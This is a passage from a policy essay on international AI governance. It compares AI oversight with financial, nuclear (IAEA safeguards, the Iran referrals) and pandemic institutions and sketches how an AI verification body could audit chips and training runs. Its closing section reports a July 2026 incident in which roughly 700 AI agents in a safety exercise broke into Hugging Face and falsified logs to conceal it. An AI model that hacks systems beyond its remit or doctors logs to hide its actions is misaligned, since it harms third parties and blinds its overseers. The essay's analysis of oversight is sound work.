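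The final version came out on 15 October, with stronger advice on AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear triggers for when an agent needs a person's approval. A bank might let an agent refund a customer $50 but require approval for $5,000. The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", explaining that agents don't reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB added that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools. A bank may therefore have to reassess an agent it has already approved.

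Four months from draft to final text is fast compared with the surcharge, and shows that a hub can revise its advice quickly when that advice is not binding. But the practices cover firms that use AI, not firms that build it. When the FSB announced the draft in June, it acknowledged that it had not designed the practices for the recent risks from frontier models, though some of the practices would help.

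Bailey took up those risks in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, which the FSB published on 31 August. He considered cyberattacks the most immediate danger, because frontier AI could change their speed, scale and cost, and because so many financial firms rely on the same few technology suppliers. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), he wanted firms, among other measures, to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. He also warned that differences between countries' laws and defences could become a weakness, since an attack that begins in a poorly protected country may spread to others.

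The FSB can pursue much of this with its own members, for example by encouraging bank supervisors to run exercises or comparing how countries oversee technology suppliers. Bailey's other priority, the safe release of models around the world, is harder for it to act on. Its mandate is financial stability, and its members supervise banks and markets, not AI laboratories. In a statement about the letter, the FSB (2026) promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise", without defining the limits of either. Bailey therefore left it to individual jurisdictions to ensure that developers release models safely, though by his own account many jurisdictions have no system for doing so.

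## Separate verification and the example of the nuclear regime

A rule against releasing dangerous models gives other countries little assurance unless somebody they trust can check whether companies follow it. No existing AI body has inspectors for this. In the nuclear regime, a separate organization has handled verification for more than half a century. One treaty contains the main obligations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep them, and the UN Security Council decides whether to punish those that do not.

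### Who does what in nuclear control

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them and to accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

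| Institution | Task | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Sets the obligations | Negotiated in the 1960s, in force since 1970 |
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear material and facilities | Began work in 1957 and took on the NPT's inspections in the 1970s |
| Euratom and the Brazilian-Argentine agency ABACC | Inspect alongside the IAEA in their regions | European treaty of 1957, South American agreement of 1991 |
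| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Coordinates controls on nuclear exports | Suppliers' response to India's nuclear test of 1974 |
| Preparatory commission of the test-ban organization | Runs sensors that detect nuclear explosions | Test-ban treaty of 1996 |
| UN Security Council | Decides on sanctions or force | UN Charter of 1945 |

States designed only part of the nuclear regime together. The IAEA's founding statute already required its Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states, to report violations to the Security Council. The NPT's negotiators relied on the existing agency instead of creating a new inspectorate, and within a few years governments settled on a standard safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material in a country.

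Other parts of the nuclear regime were added after failures. India made the nuclear device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and supplier countries began meeting the next year to tighten their export rules. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to those they regularly visited. Their agreement with Iraq had given them little practical means of looking for undeclared material. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each state chooses whether to accept it, and more than 140 have brought it into force.

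The test ban developed separately. Its treaty is still not in force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. The preparatory commission nevertheless operates about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's tests. It sends the data to member states, which judge for themselves whether an explosion was nuclear. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, so states have so far accepted shared monitoring but not inspections.

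The arrangement is a regime complex that nobody planned as a whole, and states have added links to it over time. Some of its bodies also duplicate each other's work. Euratom inspects civil nuclear material throughout the European Union, and ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The IAEA uses their results but draws its own conclusions, because countries outside these regions have less reason to trust inspections done by neighbours.

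### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin when a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and how its facilities are designed. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board. The original rule let a state wait to provide design information for a new plant until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. A stricter rule from the 1990s requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped following the stricter rule in February 2021, although the IAEA considers it binding.

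The next step is accounting. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If measurements at the end of the year show only 546 kg, then 4 kg is unaccounted for. Scales and chemical tests are never exact, so the inspectors work out whether measurement error could explain the gap.

During an inspection, inspectors count containers, weigh some of them, take samples and review camera footage. They also seal containers so that nobody needs to measure the contents again while the seal is intact. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if inspectors lose it, they have to measure everything again. They also wipe surfaces and send the cloths to laboratories that can detect tiny particles of uranium, sometimes years after the material has gone.

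The IAEA inspects nuclear material more often when it could be turned into a bomb more quickly. It aims to check highly enriched uranium about once a month, and treats 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, as roughly enough for one weapon. The agency estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. About 265 kg of that was uranium-235, hence the widely reported figure of ten bombs, although Iran would have to enrich the material further.

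The inspectors report their results to the IAEA's director general, who reports to the Board. The director general's staff establish the facts, but in practice the Board votes on whether those facts amount to non-compliance. The Board can also find that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material". This finding requires no proof that anyone diverted material, so a state cannot avoid it by keeping inspectors out.

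In the last step, referral, the Board reports non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The statute says the Board "shall" do this but sets no deadline, and it does not require the Council to respond.

### Iran's first referral and the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water facility at Arak. Iran could argue that it had not yet needed to declare Natanz, since Iran was still under the 180-day rule and no nuclear material had arrived. But inspectors then discovered that Iran had imported and enriched uranium without telling them. In November 2003 the director general reported that Iran had concealed parts of its programme for 18 years.

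The Board criticized Iran but did not find it in non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, and they preferred to continue negotiating. The Board adopted the finding only after Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005, and it delayed referring Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed its first sanctions in December, more than four years after the disclosures.

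In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit enrichment to 3.67% and accept wider inspections. Security Council resolution 2231, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, provided that seven earlier resolutions on Iran would end "upon receipt" of an IAEA report that Iran had taken the agreed steps. The report came on 16 January 2016, and the resolutions ended that day. The Council needed no further vote because its members had agreed in advance what the report would trigger. In 2006 it had taken the Council two resolutions and more than ten months to get from the referral to sanctions.

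The same resolution allowed the old sanctions to be restored. If a participant in the deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return with a veto. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded its limits. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and six of the old resolutions came back into force in September. Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that, a year later, the committee responsible for overseeing the sanctions was paralysed. The procedure could restore the sanctions without Russia and China's consent, but it could not make them help enforce the sanctions.

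### The second referral

The second case concerned uranium traces that inspectors began finding at undeclared Iranian sites in 2019. They investigated for six years with limited Iranian cooperation, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation.

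Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on procedures for resuming inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the IAEA reported two months later that Iran had taken no steps to carry them out. On 20 November the Board asked for more detailed reports, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Since a second war began in February 2026, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which is not where Iran kept its highly enriched uranium.

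In February the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic on commercial satellite images outside the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. It also doesn't know exactly where at Isfahan Iran's declared fourth enrichment plant is. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site, but nobody outside Iran can confirm how much survives.

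Diplomacy outside the IAEA also complicated inspections. After an interim deal between the United States and Iran in June 2026, Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran insisted on a final deal first (Scripps News, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). By September the visits had not happened, and the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

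The table follows the two cases from one institution to the next.

| Handover | What passed | 2002–2006 | 2019–2026 | Where politics intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors to Board | Evidence of undeclared material and activities | 15 months from the disclosures to the main report | About 6 years from the first traces to a full assessment | Iran restricted access; governments were negotiating over the wider nuclear programme |
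| Board's finding | Judgement that Iran had broken its agreement | 22 months | 12 days | European talks delayed the first finding |
| Board to Security Council | The finding and supporting resolutions | 4 months | 15 months | The Board twice held back to give Iran more time |
| Council's response | Demands or sanctions | About 6 months to a binding demand, 10 to the first sanctions | No new sanctions known by the end of November 2026 | Russia and China can veto |

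Delaying a referral was not always a mistake, since in 2003 it secured a temporary suspension of enrichment. The four governments behind the 2026 resolution said the Board had postponed a mandatory step for more than a year to give Iran further opportunities, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). But because the Board can always hope for another concession, a state under investigation has reason to keep offering small ones.

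Iran denies any violation. Its foreign ministry said the alleged non-compliance stems from the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The attacks explain part of the lost access, since no agency would keep inspectors in a country under bombardment, but they don't explain the finding itself, which came before the first attack and concerned traces that inspectors had spent years investigating. The four governments also cited the IAEA's view that no safety problem now prevents inspectors from reaching the damaged sites.

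Iran has a stronger complaint about who was judging it. The United States sits on the Board, sponsored the referral and was at war with Iran when the Board voted. Grossi had reminded the Board in June 2025 that IAEA members regard attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of international law. But at the end of November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief was still arguing that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

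At the Security Council in October, Grossi pressed Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November he suggested gradual technical steps that could lead to the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran, Russia and China answered that full inspections would require an end to attacks and credible guarantees against new ones (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group had called the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the Security Council "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

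A single world nuclear agency might not have done better. The great powers would probably have insisted on a veto over its sanctions too, and its inspectors would also have had to leave in a war. Separate verification did protect the factual reporting to some extent. Grossi's reports described the loss of access in much the same terms whether the Board was preparing to refer Iran or to wait.

### Promoter and inspector in one agency

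The IAEA's statute requires it to spread the benefits of nuclear energy as well as prevent military use. The agency helps countries treat cancer with radiation, control insect pests and plan power stations. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, so it might seem that the IAEA should be broken up too.

The IAEA's conflict of interest is milder, however. It doesn't build or license commercial reactors, so an unfavourable inspection doesn't make one of its own products look unsafe. Its inspectors also work in a separate department. With a harsh report, it risks losing a member state's goodwill.

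Promotion also helps build political support for inspection. Most member states have no enrichment plants and might see little benefit in funding inspectors to visit those that do. Assistance gives them a reason to take part. In May 2026 a drone strike damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and the station had to rely on backup diesel generators. In a statement to the Board released in June, Grossi said that the staff on duty had responded effectively and that his agency had trained them for such an emergency (IAEA, 2026).

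The arrangement has drawbacks. Skills for civilian nuclear work can be useful in a weapons programme, and the IAEA was running 55 assistance projects in Iran when the Security Council first imposed sanctions. In 2007 the Board suspended or limited 22 of them. Developing countries on the Board have also often wanted more money for assistance in return for agreeing to a larger inspection budget.

The failures in Iraq and Iran had more to do with narrow access rights and disagreements among governments than with the IAEA's promotion of nuclear power. An AI verification body could probably also offer assistance, such as training regulators in poorer countries, without much damage to its credibility. If it developed or supplied models itself, it would be much closer to the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

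### What an AI verification body would check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would have a single agency both set limits on AI training and check compliance with them. A separate verification body would check compliance with rules written by others, and it would have at least four things to examine.

| Subject | Question | Evidence | Rule-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Are the chips where the owner says they are? | Sales records, serial numbers, electricity use, site visits | Governments that set a computing threshold |
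| Training runs | Did a company exceed a limit or train without permission? | Computer logs, saved copies of the model from different stages | The same governments |
| Model evaluations | Did the developer run the required tests properly? | Independent repetition of the tests on the same model | A standard-setter for frontier AI |
| Security | Could an outsider steal the model? | Access records, staged break-ins, interviews | The same standard-setter |

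The amount of work verification involves depends mainly on the threshold for oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals whose lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. If one advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a company would need about 2,900 of these chips for 100 days to reach 10²⁵, but a single chip would reach 10²¹ in a month. Inspectors could realistically find sites with thousands of chips, but they could not find every office with one.

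For large sites, sampling would help. If a company has secretly moved 1% of its 100,000 registered chips elsewhere, and inspectors try to locate 300 registered chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the company has moved only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. Nuclear inspectors apply the same principle when they check some containers instead of all of them.

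After locating the chips, inspectors still need to check how they were used. A company could save copies of a model at different stages of training, along with the data it used between them. Inspectors could rerun a few short stretches of the training and check whether each produces nearly the same model as the next saved copy. They would have to do this inside a secure site, since the copies and data are among a company's most valuable secrets. The method would miss training on unregistered chips, so it depends on the chip count.

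Model evaluations are harder to verify than either, because the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British AI institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also discuss Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens is probably little help in making one, but a model that can answer them does not necessarily enable a beginner to succeed in a laboratory. Righetti suggests working backwards from a result that would convince policymakers, such as one from a controlled trial in which beginners attempt relevant tasks with and without the model.

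Until such tests exist, the verification body should make narrower claims. It could confirm that a company ran the prescribed test on the right version of a model and reported the true score. The rule-maker would decide whether that score makes the model too dangerous to release. This division would also protect the inspectors, who could admit that a test was poor even when the company had performed it correctly.

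The verification body should also be able to report that it cannot verify something, as the IAEA does with Iran. If a company refuses access to 5,000 of its chips, inspectors may never be able to prove that it trained a prohibited model on them. But if the rules make refusing access a violation, inspectors can still establish a violation by showing that the company refused.

Scholefield and colleagues go further, proposing that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, security and company governance, with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. That would avoid a delay like the 15 months between the finding against Iran and its referral, but it would give inspectors a power that governments have reserved for the Security Council in nuclear matters. The present network only compares test methods, and it is hard to imagine the American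 government letting the network's foreign members halt an American company's training run.

### Inspecting companies or certifying countries

An international body could inspect companies itself or, as the OECD does with bribery, check whether each country polices its own companies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) take the second approach, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. A country would qualify by adopting the international standards and enforcing them at home.

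Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek the certificate. Participating states would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods contain AI or depend on it in their supply chains. They would also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips and other inputs for AI. Ho and colleagues had suggested similar import restrictions, but the export ban adds pressure on countries that export little but want to build AI.

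Aviation offers a partial test. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's aviation authority no longer met international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, even if they were well run. Mexico changed its laws, trained more inspectors, and regained its rating in September 2023. The penalty put pressure on the government by restricting airlines that wanted to grow, but it took more than two years to work.

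Inspecting 60 companies in 12 countries once a year would take 60 visits. An organization that certified countries could instead audit the 12 national regulators and visit one company in each country, for a total of 24 visits. It would also see fewer company secrets. But if one regulator were protecting one of its five companies, a single random visit in that country would have only a 20% chance of reaching that company.

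The better choice therefore depends on which models the rules cover. Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ calculations. A company could reach that in 100 days with only about 290 of the same chips as before. Many companies in many countries could do so, which makes certification attractive. If the rules cover only the most advanced models, most of the companies covered are in the United States and China. Certification would then save few visits, and those two countries' regulators would have the strongest reason to protect their companies.

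Under nuclear safeguards, each state has to run its own system of nuclear accounting, and the IAEA checks the results with its own measurements. An AI regime could also divide the work, relying on certified regulators for most companies and sending international inspectors to the handful that train the largest models.

The trade condition also has weaknesses. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, so the import ban would work better for online AI services than for ordinary goods. The chip ban could persuade a country that depends on imports. It would be a weaker threat to China, which already faces American restrictions and is developing its own chips, and weaker still to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones.

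Political pressure can also produce exceptions. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has generally required any customer that the NPT does not recognize as a nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and is not a party to the NPT, after the United States campaigned for the change. A requirement for AI certification would face the same pressure whenever a major power wanted to trade with an uncertified ally.

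### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Critics of nuclear models for AI point out that AI has many civilian uses, is hard to detect and comes mostly from private companies. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that the comparison can still supply concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas where the technologies differ. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, but whether to copy its inspections depends on what inspectors can find and count.

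Software is a serious problem for any accounting system because a thief can copy it without removing the original. Stealing 4 kg of uranium leaves a 4 kg shortfall in the plant's accounts, but the accounts still balance after someone copies a model. Security checks make theft less likely but cannot rule it out. Hatz describes work by Ord on the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite extreme secrecy. Ord concludes that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even under similar protection.

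A thief who steals a model still needs many chips to train a successor or run millions of copies, but a small group that wants help with one toxin may need only a few machines. Verification could therefore control the training of dangerous models much better than their use after a leak.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, and Hatz finds that several proposals treat them this way. They are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, so a register of new chips is feasible. But companies have already installed millions of unregistered chips, which inspectors would have to find to establish a starting inventory. The same chips can run a hospital's schedule or train a model that attacks power stations. Uranium's level of enrichment indicates whether it could be meant for weapons, but inspectors would learn much less from a room full of chips without records of what they were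 used for.

Governments also disagree more about the dangers of AI than they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, and even then shared fear did not bring about international control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their account the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

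The United States and China could share a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states, even if they disagree about the risk of losing control of AI. The NPT could function without inspections of the American or Soviet arsenals, since its inspections served mainly to stop other countries from acquiring weapons. But an AI treaty that exempted American and Chinese laboratories from inspection would leave most frontier AI unchecked.

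## Emergency coordination and the example of pandemic response

No international body yet coordinates the response to AI emergencies. Disease control is the closest large precedent, because governments have cooperated on outbreaks since the nineteenth century and several specialized organizations shared the work during COVID-19.

### The stages of an emergency

An emergency system has seven stages. The table shows who did most of the work at each one during COVID-19.

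| Stage | What has to happen | Main bodies in COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that something is wrong | Hospitals and health officials in Wuhan, China |
| Notification | The news reaches those who have to respond | Chinese authorities, World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Verification | Experts confirm the report and look for the cause | Chinese laboratories, WHO |
| Declaration | An authority announces an international emergency | WHO's director-general |
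| Response | People act to limit the damage | National governments, with advice from WHO |
| Supply | Money, equipment and medicines reach those who need them | CEPI, Gavi, UNICEF, Global Fund, World Bank, national agencies |
| Review | Outsiders work out what went wrong | An independent panel that WHO's members requested, outside evaluators |

Supply was the most divided stage. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) paid for vaccine development, while Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, negotiated purchases. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, shipped most of the doses. The Global Fund, which normally fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, financed tests, oxygen and protective equipment. In October 2020 the World Bank offered developing countries up to $12 billion for vaccines, tests and treatments. National regulators decided which vaccines were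 safe enough to use. The American government spent billions of dollars helping companies develop and manufacture them.

These bodies did not always have to wait for one another. On 23 January 2020, WHO's director-general decided not to declare an emergency yet. The same day, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine projects, including one by the American company Moderna. If CEPI had been a department of WHO, its staff might have found it awkward to spend money on an outbreak that their own director had just declined to call an emergency.

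A badly designed trigger can delay emergency funding. In 2017 the World Bank set up a form of pandemic insurance, partly by selling bonds to investors who would lose money if a pandemic struck. To protect those investors, the terms allowed a payout only after an outbreak had lasted 12 weeks and met several thresholds for deaths and spread. The insurance paid $196 million in April 2020, when COVID-19 had already reached nearly every country.

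### Thirty days from the first report to the declaration

The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, govern the early stages of pandemic response. A country has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and another 24 to notify WHO if it could become an international emergency. WHO can also pick up unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. Only WHO's director-general can declare an emergency, after consulting a committee of experts.

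- 31 December 2019: Wuhan's health commission published a notice about 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. WHO's office in China found it online.
- 1 January 2020: WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information.
- 3 January: China gave WHO details of 44 cases.
- 5 January: WHO alerted all its members.
- 11 January: A team in Shanghai published the virus's genome. Other Chinese laboratories had sequenced most of it more than a week earlier.
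- 13 January: Thailand confirmed the first case outside China.
- 20 January: Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. WHO staff made their first visit to Wuhan.
- 22–23 January: WHO's emergency committee met and could not agree, so the director-general waited.
- 30 January: The committee met again, and he declared an emergency. The virus had reached 18 countries outside China.

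The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting, about a week earlier than it did. But the panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments did little after the declaration until hospitals began to fill. Most acted in March, around the time WHO started calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the regulations.

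Divided responsibilities explain little of this delay, because WHO was already responsible for receiving reports, requesting confirmation and declaring the emergency. It lost time because it depended on information that China released slowly, and because its own experts disagreed. Once it declared the emergency, no government had to act on the declaration. A world health agency with more departments would have had the same problems unless states had also given it the right to enter a country uninvited and to order governments to respond.

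### How COVAX fell short

In April 2020 WHO and its partners began a joint effort to develop and share tests, treatments and vaccines. Its vaccine arm was COVAX, which CEPI, Gavi, WHO and UNICEF ran. They hoped that rich and poor countries would buy vaccines through one pool, so that every participant could vaccinate about 20% of its people before any vaccinated a larger share. Their target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

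COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021. Its first delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began its own vaccination campaign. In mid-May, UNICEF said COVAX had delivered about 65 million doses when it should have delivered 170 million. The total passed 240 million by early September and reached 1 billion on 15 January 2022, so COVAX had delivered less than half its target by the deadline. It had supplied nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, two years after the deadline.

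Much of the early shortfall came from money arriving too late. COVAX had raised about $2.4 billion for its 92 poorer members by the end of 2020. In July of that year, the United States had agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses from Pfizer and BioNTech alone. Manufacturers had limited capacity, and COVAX could not sign large contracts with money that donors had not yet given. It eventually raised far more, but by then other buyers were ahead of it in the queue for doses.

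COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the country kept the doses for its own people. The institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until November. More suppliers would have reduced the damage, although few other companies had doses to sell in early 2021.

Rich countries made both problems worse by hoarding vaccines. Several ordered enough to vaccinate their populations more than twice, partly in case some vaccines failed. In May 2021 the independent panel asked them to give poorer countries at least 1 billion doses by September, but they gave far fewer. COVAX also let its richest members buy outside the pool. This removed much of the pool's bargaining power, but those members probably would not have joined otherwise.

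The separation of CEPI, Gavi and UNICEF did not cause any of these failures. A single vaccine agency with the same budget and legal powers would have waited in the same queue for vaccines, and India could also have stopped shipments to it.

The division did more harm later, when vaccines had become plentiful. A 2022 external evaluation of the joint effort found that its informal structure had left accountability unclear and that poorer countries had too little influence over it. Nobody had made sure that clinics would be ready when the doses arrived. COVAX was responsible for getting vaccines into a country, while a separate group that included the World Bank and the Global Fund was supposed to strengthen health systems. That group was the weakest part of the effort. In spring 2021 the Democratic Republic of the Congo gave back 1.3 million of its 1.7 million doses because it could not use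 them before they expired. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down about 100 million donated doses, mostly because the expiry date was too close.

Donors share the blame for those expiry dates, since they often gave away vaccines they no longer wanted. But an organization responsible for vaccinations, not just deliveries, would have had a stronger reason to refuse such gifts or to pay for refrigerators and nurses first. A planned division of responsibilities could achieve the same by requiring a funded delivery plan before each shipment.

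### Repairs to the health system

Governments have since tried to fix several of these problems through separate agreements. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. WHO's director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. Before this change, governments could wait for WHO to call an outbreak a "pandemic", even though the word had no legal meaning. But the declaration does not let WHO enter a country without permission, and WHO's recommendations are still not binding.

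The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, deals mainly with supply. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to WHO as they produce it, donating at least half of that. If manufacturers worldwide produced 1 billion doses a month and participants made 60% of them, WHO would receive 120 million doses a month, including at least 60 million free, without having to raise the money first. This would have helped COVAX a great deal in early 2021. The agreement also asks for export restrictions to be targeted and temporary, but it doesn't forbid them, so India could restrict exports again.

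However, the agreement isn't in force. Countries cannot sign it until they settle an annex on how to share dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026), and 60 of them must then ratify it. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, met again in July, September and November, and now hope to present the annex to WHO's members in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

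The main dispute is about what each side receives in return. Rich countries want laboratories and companies to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that they would be handing over the data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. Countries can't ask a company for its share of doses if they don't know that it used a sequence.

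Negotiators also disagree about more basic matters. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), in September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. Drafters of an AI incident agreement would face similar questions about what counts as a serious incident and who may see the evidence, but they would not have two centuries of medical practice to draw on.

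Money for preparation comes from the Pandemic Fund, which governments and foundations set up at the World Bank in 2022. It gives poorer countries grants to improve their laboratories, disease surveillance and health workforce. It awarded about $885 million in its first two funding rounds. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that preparation required an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding, so the fund is useful but far too small. It also cannot replace money for buying vaccines once a pandemic has begun.

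The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump gave notice. It had contributed roughly $1.3 billion in 2022–23, more than any other country. With the US departure approaching, WHO's other members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. The United States has also rejected the amended regulations and stayed out of the Pandemic Agreement. It has instead sought bilateral health deals, some of which would give it access to African countries' pathogen samples. In the annex talks, these deals could weaken the bargaining position of countries that want to trade samples for vaccines.

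The division of global health work limited some of the damage from the US withdrawal from WHO. The United States stayed in the World Bank and the Global Fund, and pledged $4.6 billion to the latter in November 2025. If a single agency had done all this work, a government that objected to its handling of one outbreak might also have stopped funding AIDS treatment. But the early response to an emergency depends on WHO, and none of the other bodies can replace it in that role.

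### Who had to act on the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into it during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI was best placed to shut the agents down, but it took nine days from the start of the attack, and four from Hugging Face's disclosure, to connect the attack to its own test. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) notes that OpenAI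 acknowledged in the report, published on 26 August, that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

The case went through only some of the seven stages. Hugging Face detected the attack, OpenAI identified the source and began the response, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published outside reviews on the same day as OpenAI's report. Nobody had the authority to declare an emergency. Other companies and governments that wanted to know whether the agents had also attacked them had to search their own systems or wait for OpenAI to tell them.

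No international body had a duty to act at any point, and the nearest legal duties were regional. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, but the Commission could not enforce this until 2 August 2026, and it is unclear how far the duty covers a model still in internal testing. California, where OpenAI is based, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The definition includes loss of control over a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also includes models that deceive their developer to escape the developer's controls, which might cover agents that falsify logs, though this part excludes some behaviour during tests.

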